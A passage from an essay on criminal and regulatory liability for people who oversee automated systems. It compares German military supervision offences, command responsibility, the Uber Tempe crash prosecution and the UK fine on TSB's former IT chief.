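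Section 14 creates a lighter offence for a superior who fails to supervise properly. The maximum sentence is five years if the failure is intentional and three if it is negligent. The superior is guilty only if a subordinate then commits a crime under the code that the superior could have seen was imminent and could have prevented. A civilian superior is liable only if the danger was discernible "without more", which presumably means without further investigation. Both sections also cover people who exercise effective control in a business.

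Under section 4 of the code, the harm therefore sets the scale of the punishment. Under section 14, it determines whether there is an offence. The maximum sentence for negligence under section 14 is three years, whether the soldiers stole a car or killed a hundred people, though a judge could choose a longer sentence within that limit for graver crimes.

Outside international crimes, German soldiers face a similar offence of deficient supervision. Here too, the offence is complete only if the superior's failure caused a serious consequence, at least through negligence, according to the text reproduced in TU Dresden's teaching material. The maximum sentence is three years, or six months if the superior broke his duty through gross carelessness rather than deliberately.

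This is probably the most useful model for oversight duties, because it lets a court convict a supervisor for an unwitting failure without treating her as though she had killed someone. If a prison sentence expresses retributive blame, the model also contradicts Danaher's claim that ordinary negligence is too slight for such blame. A defender of Danaher could reply that lawmakers punish negligent commanders to deter others, or that courts should reserve prison for severe negligence.

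### Danaher's doubts about robot makers

Danaher discusses extending command responsibility to business, so that senior managers would answer for their company's robots. This might make managers more cautious about releasing a dangerous robot, or lead them to build in an off switch. Danaher accepts that it could close the retribution gap but gives three reasons for doubt.

One is his dilemma about strict and relaxed rules. He uses Yamashita's case to illustrate the danger of a strict rule. Later law shows that courts can avoid such a rule, since both the ICTY and the ICC deny that command responsibility is a form of strict liability. But Bemba's acquittal shows how much a court may demand before it convicts under a more relaxed rule.

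Acquitting an overseer matters more for robots than for armies. A court that acquits a commander can still try the soldiers who committed the murders, but if it acquits the manager of a company whose robot killed someone, there may be nobody else to try.

Danaher also worries that a demanding rule would slow useful robotics. A self-driving car that has fewer accidents than human drivers could save lives, but a company might abandon it if its managers risked prison whenever it hit someone. He asks whether the retribution gap is serious enough to justify slowing such technology. The danger is much smaller if managers have to take only reasonable measures, since they can then use the technology and still avoid punishment. Some danger remains, because cautious managers may not trust a court to judge reasonableness without hindsight.

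His remaining doubt is that people scattered around the world can now build a robot or an AI system together without any clear hierarchy, whereas a large company has managers who can give orders. The ICTY's test of effective control helps a little, because it depends on who could actually prevent the harm and not on formal rank. It also allows several superiors to be responsible for the same crime. But no one would meet the test in a network where nobody controls anyone else.

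In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) suggest separating the duty to identify a problem from the duty to solve it when nobody has complete control or a complete overview. A volunteer who finds that a program miscalculates children's doses may have no power to correct it, but she can have a duty to tell the people who do. Under their proposal, she would be partially liable because she is partially responsible. They also consider presuming everyone involved liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. That might be acceptable for compensation, but it would be unfair for punishment, where the prosecution has to prove guilt.

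Danaher's third doubt also applies less strongly to overseers than to makers. Even if a scattered network built the pharmacy system, the hospital that uses it has managers, rotas and named pharmacists.

Danaher does not discuss a further difficulty. Command responsibility begins with a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. To adapt the doctrine, lawmakers would have to replace the crime with a harm. A commander who knowingly lets soldiers murder prisoners is close to taking part in the murders. But a system that sometimes gives a wrong dose may still be worth using, so a manager who keeps using it, knowing that it will cause some deaths, has not necessarily done anything wrong. A prosecutor would have to show that she ignored an unjustified risk, not just that she knew there would be harm.

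### The Tempe crash

The best-known prosecution of someone whose job was to watch an automated system is that of Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver for Uber. On 18 March 2018, one of the company's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her task was to monitor the road and the automated system, and to take control if the system failed to deal with a hazard.

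The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system.

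The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while she looked at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did.

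Vasquez's case therefore seems to meet the five conditions for derivative blame. She had a duty to watch the road, she breached it, and the harm was the type her duty was meant to prevent. Proper monitoring would probably have prevented it. The most contestable condition is fault, since Uber had given her a monotonous job and done little to help her stay alert. That would be a strong excuse for a driver whose attention drifted while she was trying to watch, but it is weaker for one who looked at a phone. Keeping her eyes on the road was simple, although she might have found it hard to do for a whole shift.

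Uber had breached its duty to equip Vasquez, the driver, but prosecutors charged only her. In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Elish's moral crumple zone describes part of what happened, because the person with the least power over the design of the test faced the criminal charge. Custers and colleagues count blaming an operator merely for being nearest as a type of liability gap. But Vasquez was not merely the nearest operator, because the board found a lapse of her own. If the outcome was unjust, it was because the managers faced no comparable consequence for their failures.

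In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness but doesn't require that anyone be hurt, whereas negligent homicide requires a death but only gross negligence.

Vasquez formally admitted a worse state of mind and a smaller harm than the original charge alleged. This is weak evidence for any philosophical view, because a plea bargain also reflects what each side thinks it could prove at trial. But the result was much closer to a penalty for a dangerous lapse than to one for a death. The death probably still mattered a great deal, since prosecutors seem unlikely to take an interest in a test driver who looked at her phone and hit nobody.

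### A fine for a failed migration

Britain's rules for senior bankers come closer to the proposal to assign duties in advance. Each senior manager is responsible for part of the firm's business and must take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulation, a duty that the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright identifies as Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2. The manager does not have to guarantee compliance, and can breach the rule without proof that anyone was harmed.

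In April 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, which then failed. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, and some waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer. Another company had supplied the platform, and the regulator found that Abarca had not supervised this arrangement properly. The Bank of England lists three failures:

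- He did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity.
- He did not ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to operate the platform.
- He did not give enough thought to whether he should investigate further before assuring TSB's board that the supplier was ready.

A hospital manager who buys an AI system is in much the same position. She cannot inspect the supplier's code, but she can ask for test results and question them before telling the board that the system is safe. She is well able to meet this duty, whereas a pharmacist cannot always meet the duty to catch rare errors.

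The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) dates the breach from March 2016 to 22 April 2018, so most of it came before the failure. The fault therefore meets the test that it existed before the harm, though the regulator presumably looked for it because of the failure.

The PRA reduced Abarca's fine by 30 per cent, from £116,600 to £81,620, because he agreed to settle. The bank's fine was about 600 times larger. Abarca's penalty comes to less than 2p per affected customer. The regulator considered the harm, saying that his breach undermined the bank's resilience and contributed to the disruption, but it clearly did not try to match the fine to that harm. The bank had already given customers redress, so the regulator could set a personal penalty without worrying about who would pay for their losses.

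The law firm commentary *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime*, from Macfarlanes, points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, particularly the assurance he gave the board. It leaves open whether a future case might hold a senior manager liable for her staff's failings. Such a case would raise the same dispute as command responsibility, since the regulator would have to decide whether she was liable for their failings or for her own poor supervision.

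### Fault, harm and penalty compared

The table sets out these regimes. The penalties are maximums where a statute fixes one, and otherwise the penalties in the cases above.

| Regime | Duty | Fault required | Is harm required? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTY command responsibility | Prevent subordinates' crimes or punish them | Knowing of them, or having information that gives warning | Yes, a subordinate's crime, but the failure need not have caused it | Five years and two and a half years at trial, both reduced on appeal |
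| ICC Article 28 | Take necessary and reasonable measures against crimes | Soldiers knew or should have known; civilians knew or consciously disregarded clear information | Yes, a crime resulting from the failure of control | 18 years for Bemba, before his acquittal |
| German code, section 4 | Prevent a subordinate's crime | Intention | Yes, a subordinate's crime | The same as for the person who committed it, up to life |
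| German code, section 14 | Supervise properly | Intention or negligence | Yes, a crime that was discernible and preventable | Five years if intentional, three if negligent |
| Arizona, negligent homicide | Avoid causing death through criminal negligence | Gross negligence | Yes, a death | None for Vasquez, who pleaded to another offence |
| Arizona, endangerment | Avoid exposing others to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury | Recklessness | No | Three years' supervised probation for Vasquez |
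| UK Conduct Rule 2 | Take reasonable steps to ensure compliance | Falling short of reasonable steps | No | £81,620 for Abarca |

The heaviest penalties go to supervisors who knew about the danger, or at least had a warning. Those who only fell short of a reasonable standard face a few years in prison at most, and only if a serious crime followed. Where the offense doesn't require harm, the penalties in these cases were probation and a fine. Legislators and judges have mostly set the maximum punishment by the supervisor's fault, even when they let the harm affect her sentence within that limit.

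If hospitals had a rule like the British one, Emma and Frank, the pharmacists who each skipped a check, could face the same fine. If they had an offence like Germany's section 14, but one that required a patient's death instead of a crime, Emma could go to prison and Frank could not. Arizona's offences probably wouldn't cover either of them, because both offences require a substantial risk and skipping one check had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. The manager who knowingly tolerated 200,000 skipped checks a year would be at much greater risk of prosecution.
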